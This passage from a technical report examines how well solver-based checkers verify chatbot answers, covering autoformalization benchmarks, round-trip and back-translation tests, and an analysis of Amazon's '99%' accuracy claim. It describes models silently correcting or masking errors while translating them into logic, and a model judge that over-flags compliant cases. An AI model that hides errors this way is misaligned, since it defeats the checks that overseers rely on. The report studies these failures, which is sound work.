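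A contract checker could hide a chatbot's mistake when translating its answer into logic. If the answer mentions a type of leave that is not on the policy model's list, the solver will reject the formula. A language model that retries until the formula runs might substitute a similar type from the list, and nobody would see that the chatbot had offered a type of leave that doesn't exist.

### FaithformBench

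Most tests of translators use only correct statements, so they can't detect silent correction. FaithformBench, a benchmark released in August 2026, pairs each correct statement with a corrupted one. It uses 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions to mathematics problems that experts had marked as free of errors. The problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. A language model made a small change to each step, such as a different number or sign, that was meant to make it false. Three model judges found on average that 97.8% of the changes had worked, and human reviewers agreed with one of these judges on 95.9% of a sample.

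Eight models translated the steps into Lean. Four were small models trained for this purpose (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). A separate program, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each translated statement and its negation.

| | Prover proves the statement | Prover proves the negation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Truth preserved | Error induction |
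| Corrupted step | Silent correction | Falsehood preserved |

If the prover could establish neither, the result was inconclusive.

The specialised translators seldom introduced errors, and Goedel did so least often. But on the three hardest of the four problem sets, Goedel also turned corrupted steps into provable statements most often, which the benchmark's creators attribute to training that rewards provable output. All four general models were better at keeping false statements false, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower combined error scores than Goedel on every set.

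#### How an error disappears

Only some of these translations corrected the error in the ordinary sense. StepFun did when it received "2 × 54 = 118" and wrote a formula ending in 108. In other cases, the error vanished in a different way:

- A corrupted step gave the length of a line as 12 instead of 13. GPT 5.2 left out the line and wrote "12 = 12".
- Another step calculated a customer's change by adding the price to the amount paid. Claude Opus 4.7 made this false equation an assumption and then derived it from itself.
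- A problem involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. Kimina made x a whole number, although no whole number satisfies the equation. The assumptions then contradicted each other, so the prover could derive the corrupted result.

The last two are the circular and contradictory premises that a solver-based checker of answers also has to guard against.

Error induction often happened because the translation dropped a condition. One problem concerned the three solutions a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0. Each solution satisfies a³ = 1 − 3a, and the three add up to 0, so their cubes add up to 3. Herald's translation kept only the condition abc = 1. The prover refuted the translated statement with the numbers 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

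#### A second test with a different ranking

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted errors in complete proofs. When they changed one number or symbol in a proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, restored the original instead of translating the change in 92% to 96% of the outputs that clearly contained either version. Two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, did so in 55% to 80%. Gemini also undid most of the changes made to the theorem instead of the proof.

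The prompts probably explain part of the difference. FaithformBench instructed general models not to correct mistakes and gave them an example with a wrong sum. Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that would compile, and they acknowledge that instructions to preserve errors might help. The tasks also differed, and the rest of a proof gives a model many clues to the original number. Neither study varied only the instruction to preserve errors, so its effect is unknown. Developers of a checker should still include it because it is easy to add, but they shouldn't assume that it works.

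#### What the benchmark misses

FaithformBench tests only whether truth and falsehood survive translation. A program that wrote "1 = 1" for every correct step and "1 = 2" for every corrupted one would get a perfect score without translating anything. Mistranslations that a test of truth cannot find are common even in reference material. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 Lean translations from ProofNet, a set of mathematics problems. Of these, 104 were false, and another 100 were not false but still did not match the original text. FaithformBench also depends on its prover, because a mistranslation that the prover can neither prove nor refute counts as inconclusive.

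The rates should not be applied to contracts. A false sum is false in any context, and a model may have learned the correct one in training. But whether a 60-day refund period is wrong depends on the contract, so a model that hasn't been given the contract doesn't have the correct figure to restore. It may still replace an unusual term with a common one, which could hide a chatbot's mistake or distort a correct answer about an unusual contract. If the variable descriptions mention the 30-day limit, the model has the correct figure and can more easily correct the mistake silently.

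The causes these studies suggest can also arise outside mathematics. Whether a model is translating a contract or a proof, it can be trained or prompted to produce formulas that run, and a repair loop can reward it for removing whatever stops them from running. FaithformBench proposes extending its method to other kinds of translation. To try it on a contract, a tester could take an answer that the checker approves, change "30 days" to "60 days", and see whether the checker still approves it.

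## Testing whether a translation keeps the meaning

People who formalize a policy or an answer usually have no correct formula to compare the result with. FaithformBench scores translators using statements already known to be either true or corrupted. A translation of an airline's refund policy has to be checked by having people read the formula, running test cases, translating the formula back into English or repeating the translation, and each of these tests misses some errors.

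| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human or model reading | The text and the formula | Small faults, and definitions that are elsewhere |
| Test cases | The formula's result and the expected one | Cases nobody tried, and conditions without a variable |
| Back-translation, compared in English | The text and a description of the formula | Details that the description leaves out |
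| Round trip, compared by a solver | Two formulas, one made from a description of the other | Anything the original formula left out |
| Agreement between translations | Several formulas for one text | Mistakes they share |
| Uncertainty signals | How much the model's output varies | Mistakes the model makes every time |

### People and models as readers

The obvious test is to have someone compare the text with the formula. Readers need training in logic, and even trained readers disagree. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers independently judge translations of university mathematics into Lean. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases. One dispute was about whether a formula states a property if that property follows automatically from the type of an object in the formula.

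Readers can also miss an error when the information that would reveal it is elsewhere in the source, such as in a definition at the front of a statute. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem from a textbook that states in an earlier passage that its results hold for both real and complex numbers. The theorem's formula in ProofNet, a set curated by experts, covered only the complex numbers until other experts corrected it.

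Language models can judge translations in place of human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 points out of 10. This rule matched the majority verdict of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Gemini added little as a second judge, since it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers warn that such agreement between the models is not independent confirmation.

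An older judge can also wrongly reject translations by newer models. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a later review found that only 4 of its 54 rejections were translation errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it partly reviewed its own work. If a company upgrades its translator but keeps its old judge, most of the judge's rejections may therefore be false alarms.

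Current models are better at detecting that a formalization is wrong than at finding all its errors. On a benchmark of 460 formalizations, GPT-6 Astra distinguished faithful from unfaithful ones with 93% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. However, it found every error in only 34.3% of the unfaithful formalizations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more errors. A repair loop that fixes only the errors the model reports could easily leave others in place. When the researchers withheld context that a judgement depended on, Astra classified only 28.2% of the affected items as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest.

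### Letting a user decide a test case

People who can't read formulas can still say what should happen in a particular case. Monty, a program presented in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), relies on this when translating statements about Java code into formulas. One such statement is that if a position in a list is valid, it will hold the inserted element after the insertion. Two candidate formulas for it differ only when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no value". Monty finds such a case by running the code on generated inputs, and the user decides whether the statement should hold there.

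A lawyer could do the same for the sales contract in the previous section by answering a question such as "The buyer returns standard goods after 10 days with the seal broken. Is a refund due?" But this question comes up only if the candidate formulas give different answers to it. If they all leave out the seal, the lawyer won't be asked about it. In Monty's main test, a question that could lead to the right formula came up in only 9 of 416 tasks with each of two models. The answers in that test came from the known correct formula, so it doesn't show how well real users would do.

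Monty also describes each candidate in English and has a model compare the description with the original text, clause by clause. The researchers measured these scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct formula scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The clause-by-clause comparison reached 0.66, and a judge that saw the text and the formula directly reached 0.62, so both are weak tests on their own.

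The whole program helped weak models more than strong ones. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, the share of returned formulas that were right rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. With Claude Opus 4.8, on a smaller sample, it rose from 90.6% to 92.6%. Monty did poorly on 66 statements that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Only 61% of the formulas it returned for these were right with the better of two models, and 23% with Qwen. This is a serious weakness because a checker is meant to catch wrong statements. Liu and colleagues suspect that models tend to write formulas that look valid.

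### The round trip

Amrollahi and colleagues let a solver make the comparison, which requires a second formula. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates a rule into formula A.
2. In a new call, the model translates A into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another new call, it translates that English into formula B.
4. Z3 searches for a case in which A and B differ, by testing whether not (A = B) can be true.

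If Z3 finds no such case, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. If it finds one, at least one translation has changed the meaning. A model then reads the rule, both formulas and the back-translation, picks the first step that went wrong and explains the fault. The system repairs only that step, repeats the later ones and tests again, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. All translations had to use a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates, which people and a language model had prepared together. The table gives the share of rules that passed. "Starting over" means repeating all three translations whenever the test failed, instead of repairing one.

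| Rules and translating model | No repair | Starting over | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | same |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | same |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair helped GPT-5.2 less than starting over because GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosis. It identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. The researchers had prompted it to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they prompted it to consider all the steps together, the share of traffic-rule diagnoses that identified the first translation as faulty fell from 84% to 9%. Using Claude for the diagnosis also solved the problem and roughly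 halved the number of model calls per repaired traffic rule. Two further runs of each experiment gave similar results, except that Claude's small advantage over starting over on wildlife rules disappeared.

The higher pass rates may overstate how much the formulas improved. A checker would use formula A, but repairing the back-translation or B leaves A unchanged. With Claude on traffic rules, only a quarter of the diagnoses attributed the disagreement to the first translation, so most of the repairs removed a disagreement without changing A. Such a repair usefully clears a false alarm if A was already correct, but it can also let a wrong formula pass.

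#### Rules that resisted repair

None of the repair methods worked for 26 rules with at least one of the models. The researchers found four recurring patterns in them:

- **Missing vocabulary.** The fixed list has no predicate for something the rule mentions, so A and B use different substitutes.
- **Compound conditions.** The rule nests "and" and "or", and the two formulas group them differently.
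- **Exceptions.** The rule suspends a duty under some condition. The back-translation turns the exception into a positive statement, and B then means the opposite.
- **Conditional thresholds.** A numerical limit depends on another variable, as when a following distance depends on speed, and the translations lose the connection.

These features are common in statutes and company policies. More rounds would probably not help much, because the difficulty comes from the structure of the rules. The procedure also translates each rule separately, so it can't detect a conflict with a definition in another section.

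#### Does passing mean that the formula is right?

As a separate test, Amrollahi and colleagues ran a small entailment classifier on each original rule and its back-translation, in both directions. They counted a rule as drifted if the classifier labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory. Across all their repair experiments, about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 29% of those that failed.

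The classifier is imprecise. The researchers left out its "strengthened" label because the classifier often applied it to faithful translations whose English was merely wordier than the statute. This means they would also not count a translation that really had become too strong.

They also had one of their own group, who has training in formal methods, read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts.

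| Round trip | Formulas read | Faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is in the right direction, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Eight of the 11 failures were false alarms, because formula A was faithful and a later step had gone wrong. The reader and the diagnosing model agreed on the faulty step for seven of these 11 rules.

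### How a dropped condition survives

Suppose the first translation of the sales contract leaves out the exception for a broken seal:

- **Formula A:** refund = (days ≤ 30) and not custom
- **Back-translation:** "A refund is due exactly when the buyer returns the goods within 30 days and the seller did not make them to order."
- **Formula B:** refund = (days ≤ 30) and not custom

Z3 finds no difference between the two formulas, so the rule passes. Yet if a buyer returns standard goods after 10 days with a broken seal, both formulas allow a refund that the contract denies. The second and third translations introduced no errors, but the model could not restore the missing seal condition because it was not given the contract again.

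If the first translation had included the seal and the third had dropped it, Z3 would have found a difference, and formula A would have failed the test even though it was correct. The solver tests only whether the later steps preserve A's meaning, so it exposes an error in A only if one of those steps happens to change that meaning. Passing is still some evidence that A is right, because a rule that is hard to translate the second time was probably hard the first time too. Redundant translation has a better chance of exposing a dropped condition because each translator works from the original text, but it misses the error if they all drop the same condition.

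### claimcheck: describing a formula blind

Comparing the contract with the back-translation would reveal the missing seal, because only the contract mentions one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on this comparison. One model describes the formal text in plain English without being given the requirement it came from. Another model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement but isn't given the formal text. The separation matters because a model that has just read the requirement may describe the formula as stating it even when it doesn't.

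In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal text keeps the elements from index 0 to a.Length − 1, which the first model describes as "all elements except the last one". The judge then detects the mismatch between removing the front element and removing the last.

That example is in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves whether code fulfils a written contract. The researchers used 182 Dafny items in which the contract did not match the requirement, and all 182 passed verification. (In 62 of them, the altered part was the requirement, not the contract.) The verifier does not check the code against the requirement, just as Z3 does not check against the refund policy itself. For instance, if a contract for sorting a list demands only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list fulfils it.

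#### How much the second model adds

The full benchmark has 3,234 items in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs. In about a third of them, the formal text is a harmless rewrite, for example with a double negation, so a judge can't score well by rejecting whatever looks altered. The score is the average of the share of faithful items that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful items that it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in all three methods below. The hints were a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, which claimcheck's judge also received.

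| Formal language | Single call | Single call with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

The hints account for three to five points of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from accepting more faithful items, not from catching more errors. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful items and the single call with hints rejected 95.9%, so claimcheck missed about 50 more errors. Where a wrong formula does more harm than a false alarm, the simpler method would have been the better choice for Lean.

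Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to help. When the researchers let that model see the requirement, the share of unfaithful items that the judge rejected fell by six to nine points. Also showing the judge the formal text lowered the overall score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

With the strongest of four judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the gain vanished. A single call with hints scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, and claimcheck was within a point of that on every language. This comparison used the version of claimcheck whose judge also saw the formal text, so the better version might retain a small advantage. But a single call to Gemini with hints beat the better version with Sonnet 4.6 on all four languages, so replacing the judge raised scores more than adding a second model did.

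Other results on back-translation are mixed. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, in which direct comparison clearly outperformed back-translation on Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. Their own benchmark is also easier than real translation in one respect, because most of its unfaithful items in Isabelle and Rocq negate the whole statement, whereas a translator is more likely to drop a condition. They also mention a benchmark of program specifications, Verus-SpecGym, on which a model judge missed a quarter of the failures that executable tests caught. If a formula can be run on cases with known answers, it is worth testing that way, whichever model judges the translation.

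### Uncertainty signals

Instead of comparing meanings, a checker can measure how much a model's output varies. This assumes that a model that interprets a text correctly will tend to write similar formulas each time. Ganguly and colleagues compared five models' prose answers with the answers that Z3 derived from the same models' formulas. The effect of using the formulas on accuracy varied widely, so they studied measures of this kind.

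| Model | Problem set | Prose | Formulas and Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | ProofWriter | 40.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | ProofWriter | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| o3-mini | FOLIO | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | ProntoQA | 100% | 45.0% |

The paper's abstract reports the gain of 34.8 percentage points in the first row and the loss of 44.5 in the third as the extremes, and attributes the loss to factual tasks. However, FOLIO is a set of logic problems, and the loss in the last row is even larger. On StrategyQA, which does require factual knowledge, four models lost between 8 and 23 points and o3-mini gained 1.5. The results on ProofWriter suggest that the model matters at least as much as the kind of task. All five models are now old, so the pattern may differ today.

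The researchers' main signal is grammar entropy. They have a model write several solver programs for the same question and count how often it uses each construction that the solver's language allows at a given point. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 if the model always uses the same construction and 1 if it uses two constructions equally often. The signal is the average of these entropies over the whole grammar, weighted by how often the model uses each part.

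The next table shows how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | o3-mini, ProofWriter | Flash 2.0 Lite, ProofWriter | o3-mini, StrategyQA | DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar entropy | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement between solver results | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between prose answers | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
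| Learned combination of signals | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

No single signal worked in every case. Grammar entropy was excellent for o3-mini on ProofWriter but almost useless for another model on the same problems. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, a more common signal, did worse still. They were available only for DeepSeek-v3 and scored between 0.52 and 0.70. The learned combination was the most dependable, but it needs training on examples with known answers.

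The 0.93 also seems to be based on very few mistakes. In that test, even withholding answers using a signal no better than chance left an average error rate below 1%, which probably means one or two errors in a sample of 100. The researchers report that withholding doubtful answers cut error rates by 14% to 100%, and a 100% cut is much easier to achieve when there are so few errors.

The signals are also better for ranking translations than for measuring risk. In the same ProofWriter test, grammar entropy read as a probability was off by 44 percentage points on average. A company would have to choose its threshold using a sample of its own translations that people had checked. It could then have someone read the most variable translations first, but it should also have them read a few of the most uniform ones, because a model that leaves out the broken seal every time may write very consistent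 formulas.

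## Measuring how often a checker approves wrong answers

The tests in the previous section cover only the translation step. A company that relies on a checker also needs to know how often the whole system approves a wrong answer. Amazon's advertising includes what seems to be such a figure. AWS launched its solver-based checker in August 2025 with the blog post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In a shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs".

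These claims differ because accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, while accuracy at detecting correct responses sounds like recall. Neither text defines its measure or names a test set. AWS still used the second wording in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), where it also offers "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees".

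The best public evidence is the paper by Bayless and colleagues, whose system has the same name as the product. At its strictest setting, the system had 42.7% accuracy and 15.6% recall. The only score above 99% was what the researchers call soundness, at 99.2%. Amazon may have taken its figure from that score, but it doesn't say so.

### How the researchers made the wrong answers

The test set, ConditionalQA-logic, is based on *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), an older collection of questions about British government web pages. Paid online workers saw only part of a page and invented a situation and a question. Other workers then read the whole page and recorded the answer, along with any conditions that the situation left open. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The answer is yes, if she is arranging a funeral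 in the UK.

Bayless and colleagues used 349 answers of this kind as the correct ones and added 173 that a checker should not approve. Ann's case shows how the alterations work.

| Correct verdict | Items | Method | Ann's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 103 | Contradict the conditions, for example by reversing the answer | "No, if you are arranging a funeral in the UK" |
| Satisfiable | 52 | Drop the conditions | "Yes" |
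| No translations | 14 | None: the page does not answer the question | Not applicable |
| Impossible | 4 | Merge the conditions of a "yes" and a "no" | "Yes and no, if you are arranging a funeral in the UK and another close relative is in work" |

Altering answers is an easy way to get many wrong ones, but a chatbot is more likely to give a wrong amount or invent an exception than to write "No, if you are arranging a funeral in the UK". The labels are also uncertain, because if a worker recorded a condition that the situation already met, dropping that condition would leave a right answer labelled as wrong. Sun and colleagues warn that the answers do not come from legal professionals. They had other people answer 80 of the questions, and those people scored 73.3% for matching the recorded answers and conditions exactly. Those people had little training, so not every mismatch means that the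 label was wrong.

The pages are short, and nobody reviewed the policy models the system made from them. Long documents are harder, as the airline case showed.

### What the checker approved

| | Checker approves | Checker does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 163 | 884 |
| Answer is wrong | 13 | 506 |

These are the counts when all three translations had to agree. The paper doesn't explain why the 1,566 verdicts include three for each item, but the researchers may have run the test three times.

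The checker's approval is evidence that an answer is right, since 7.4% of the approved answers (13 of 176) were wrong, compared with a third of all answers. However, the checker withheld approval from 84% of the right answers. Its accuracy was 42.7%, well below the 66.9% that a program would have had by approving everything.

The next table compares this setting with looser ones and with other methods. The panel consists of three model judges. SelfCheckGPT tests whether an answer agrees with other answers a model gives to the same question. RefChecker breaks an answer into small claims and has a model check them against the source. Logic-LM is the 2023 system that translates a whole problem for a solver.

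| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, all three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| Solver, two of three agree | 213 | 21 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 20.3% |
| Solver, one translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Panel, all three judges agree | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| Panel, two of three agree | 525 | 58 | 96.3% | 90.1% | 50.1% |
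| Panel given formal rules instead of the page, all agree | 259 | 18 | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| Logic-LM | 212 | 40 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 746 | 78 | 95.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| RefChecker | 917 | 245 | 84.4% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

A user has about the same reason to trust an approval from the strict solver as one from the strict panel, because 7.4% of the solver's approvals and 7.9% of the panel's were of wrong answers. Bayless and colleagues emphasize that the solver approved half as many wrong answers as the panel, but the panel also approved nearly twice as many right ones.

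Surprisingly, redundant translation did not make approvals more reliable. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using just one, removed 41% of the wrong approvals but 51% of the right ones. Precision fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible explanation is that all three translations share the same errors. Another is a wrong rule in the policy model, since every translation is checked against the same rules.

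The panel that read the formal policy model instead of the web page had about the same precision as the solver. Some of the benefit of formalizing a policy may therefore come from having clearer rules, regardless of what applies them.

### What the soundness score hides

Bayless and colleagues describe soundness in words as the probability that "content classified as valid is actually valid". That is precision, which was 92.6%. Their formula measures something else:

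soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all answers checked

Most of the answers in the denominator were never approved. Multiplying and dividing by the number of wrong answers gives an equivalent formula:

soundness = 1 − (false-positive rate × share of answers that are wrong)

In this test the false-positive rate was 13/519, or 2.5%, and 33% of the answers were wrong, so soundness was 1 − 0.025 × 0.33, or 99.2%. The share of wrong answers depends on the chatbot and the test set, not the checker. If 60% of the answers were wrong and the false-positive rate and recall stayed the same, soundness would fall only to 98.5%, but precision would fall to about 81%, meaning nearly one approval in five would be wrong.

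Useless checkers can score very well. A checker that rejects everything scores 100%. One that approves a random 2% of the answers in ConditionalQA-logic would score 99.3% on average, although a third of its approvals would be wrong. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, a checker that approves all of the chatbot's answers scores 99%.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to follow company policies, provides a real example. It compared a model judge with human labels on 207 cases. The judge reported violations in 77% of them and the humans in 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations, and the researchers conclude that it "systematically over-flags". Amazon's formula would give this judge a soundness of 98.1%, and its other rates would also resemble those of Amazon's checker. The figures imply that 165 cases should have been cleared and that the judge cleared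 48, 44 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 92% and a recall of 27%.

The 99.2% figure is also uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.6% to 99.5% if all 1,566 verdicts were independent, and from 98.0% to 99.7% if the three verdicts on each item always matched. Both intervals extend below 99%, so the test doesn't establish that soundness is above 99%, even for answers of this kind.

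### When caution is worth its price

The researchers chose low recall deliberately. They argue that in regulated industries a false approval is far worse than a false rejection, because a model can revise a rejected answer or a person can review it. The argument is reasonable, but whether it justifies the strict setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose a person reviews every answer the checker doesn't approve, each review costs $5, and the reviewer is always right. The table shows the total cost of handling the 1,566 answers if each wrong approval costs $20, $50 or $200. It leaves out the cost of running the checker.

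| Method | $20 per wrong approval | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | $7,830 | $7,830 | $7,830 |
| Solver, all three translations agree | $7,210 | $7,600 | $9,550 |
| Solver, one translation | $6,500 | $7,160 | $10,460 |
| Panel, all three judges agree | $6,700 | $7,480 | $11,380 |
| SelfCheckGPT | $5,270 | $7,610 | $19,310 |
| RefChecker | $6,920 | $14,270 | $51,020 |

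If a wrong approval costs $200, the strict solver is the cheapest automatic method, as the researchers' argument predicts, but having a person review everything is cheaper still. The strict solver saves 176 reviews and makes 13 wrong approvals. That is 13.5 reviews saved per wrong approval, worth about $68. If a wrong approval costs more than $68, the company loses money by using the checker's approvals. With a single translation, the break-even cost is about $80.

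The strict setting is cheaper than a single translation only when a wrong approval costs more than about $99, and above that point full review is cheaper than both. On these counts, the strict setting is therefore never the cheapest option. A different share of wrong answers would move the thresholds but not change this. However, the counts are small, and with three fewer wrong approvals the strict setting would have been cheapest within a narrow range of costs per wrong approval.

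Automatic approval is much easier to justify if the chatbot is usually right. If 95% of its answers were right and the checker's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the strict setting would save money as long as a wrong approval cost less than about 119 reviews, or nearly $600. If a mistake could do far more harm than a $600 loss, for example by injuring someone, a person should still review every answer.

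The argument also assumes that someone reviews the rejected answers. In this test, the strict setting would send 89% of all answers to the reviewer, and almost two thirds of those would be right. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, point out that false alarms take up experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. A tired reviewer who expects most rejections to be mistaken may start approving rejected answers without checking them, and the assumption that the reviewer is always right would then be false.

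### Outside tests and newer models

Independent tests of Amazon's product are scarce. tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, describes a trial using an imaginary company that insures people against zombies and vampires. The checker correctly approved the answer that basic insurance does not cover 51 zombies, but on another run it found the same exchange ambiguous. The post calls the data identical, although one printed question has "hold" and the other "held". Elsewhere the version with "held" is also approved, so the typing error may not be the cause. A handful of questions can show that verdicts vary, but it can't establish how often the checker approves wrong answers. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) relies on Amazon's own figures when it calls the loss of recall a "significant pitfall".

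The judges in Amazon's comparison are old models, mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7, and there seems to be no published test of 2026 models on ConditionalQA-logic. The closest comparison is in *PolicyGuard*, the system for reviewing confidentiality agreements. On 160 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 85.0% right when it read the company's guidelines directly. *PolicyGuard*, using the older Sonnet 4.5 with Z3, got 87.1% right, a difference of three or four decisions.

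With GPT-4.1, *PolicyGuard* judged 93.4% of the full set of 475 decisions correctly, but always answering "compliant" would score 86.5%. The share of non-compliant terms it missed is a more useful measure, and ranged from 4% to 34% between contracts. The 34% figure comes from a contract with only five non-compliant terms. *PolicyGuard* gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97% of the decisions.

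In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. They work for Aethis, which makes a competing solver-based engine. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft, and all seven errors were false rejections. A prompt written to prevent such errors reduced them to four but added 20 false approvals. By April, the error rate with the original prompt had fallen from 10% to 1.5% although the model's name was the same, so a company still relying on its March measurement would have had the wrong rate. Aethis's engine made no mistakes, but the test scored it against the formal rules it was running, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle an ordinary text.

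Neural checkers can also be made strict. Hobbs and Hinson tested two current commercial models on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims that people had compared with source documents. Each model accepted about 89% of the supported claims and about a third of the unsupported ones. Both models were highly confident that a claim was supported for a fifth of the claims, and 98.7% of those claims were supported. This result cannot be compared directly with the solver's 92.6%, because the task and the share of wrong items differ, but it shows that a company willing to accept low coverage has alternatives to a solver.

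### What to ask a vendor

A buyer or an auditor should ask how many right and wrong answers the checker approved, and how many of each it rejected. Every rate in this section can be calculated from these four counts, which also show whether a checker scores well by approving almost nothing. A score's name is not enough to establish what was measured. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measures "soundness" by false positives and reports false negatives as "completeness". Reporting both is more informative than Amazon's single score.

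A vendor that advertises a single figure should give precision at a stated recall, along with the share of wrong answers in the test, so that a buyer whose chatbot makes more or fewer mistakes can recalculate the precision. For example, the vendor could state that 93% of approvals are right when the checker approves 16% of right answers and a third of all answers are wrong. This claim is less attractive than "99%" but more useful for a company's planning.

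The test answers should come from real use, preferably from the buyer's own chatbot, with its typical mistakes in their usual proportions. People who know the policy and don't work for the vendor should label them without seeing the checker's verdicts. At least two should label each answer, so the buyer can see how often they disagree. A model judge is a poor substitute for human labelers, as the 121 false alarms in *PROBE* show. Someone should also re-examine every wrong approval, because with only 13 of them, a few bad labels matter. If five of the 13 had been right, the strict setting's precision would have been 95.5%.

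The vendor should fix the settings before the test and run the test only once. Hobbs and Hinson did this and also released their verdict on each claim. The test also has to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong takes about 300 approvals with no mistakes. Amazon's strict setting approved 11% of the answers in ConditionalQA-logic, so it would need about 2,700 labelled answers to reach 300 approvals. The buyer should repeat at least part of the test whenever the policy, the chatbot or one of the checker's models changes.

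## Acting on the verdict: revision, refusal, human review and hostile input

Amazon's checker only reports its findings, so a company has to decide in advance what its chatbot should do after each verdict. The actions below mostly follow AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*. The last column shows what may be wrong with the policy model if the same verdict keeps coming back.

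| Verdict | What to do with the answer | Possible fault in the policy model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Release it if no part is untranslated | Rule too generous |
| Satisfiable | Add the missing condition or ask the user for the missing fact | Missing rule |
| Invalid | Rewrite it, and refuse to answer if that fails | Missing exception |
| Impossible | Ask the user about the contradiction | Conflicting rules |
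| Translation ambiguous | Ask the user what they meant | Vague or overlapping variables |
| Too complex | Split it or refuse to answer | Too many variables |
| No translations | Treat it as unchecked | Missing variable |

AWS's list does not include human review, although Bayless and colleagues suggest passing rejected answers to experts. Human review is the natural next step when rewriting the answer and asking questions have failed, or when the policy model itself seems wrong.

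AWS gives inconsistent advice on untranslated text. On one page, it recommends serving an off-topic answer without this check. The sample code there ranks "No translations" above Valid, so an answer with an unchecked part can count as Valid overall. Elsewhere, AWS calls untranslated content a warning signal.

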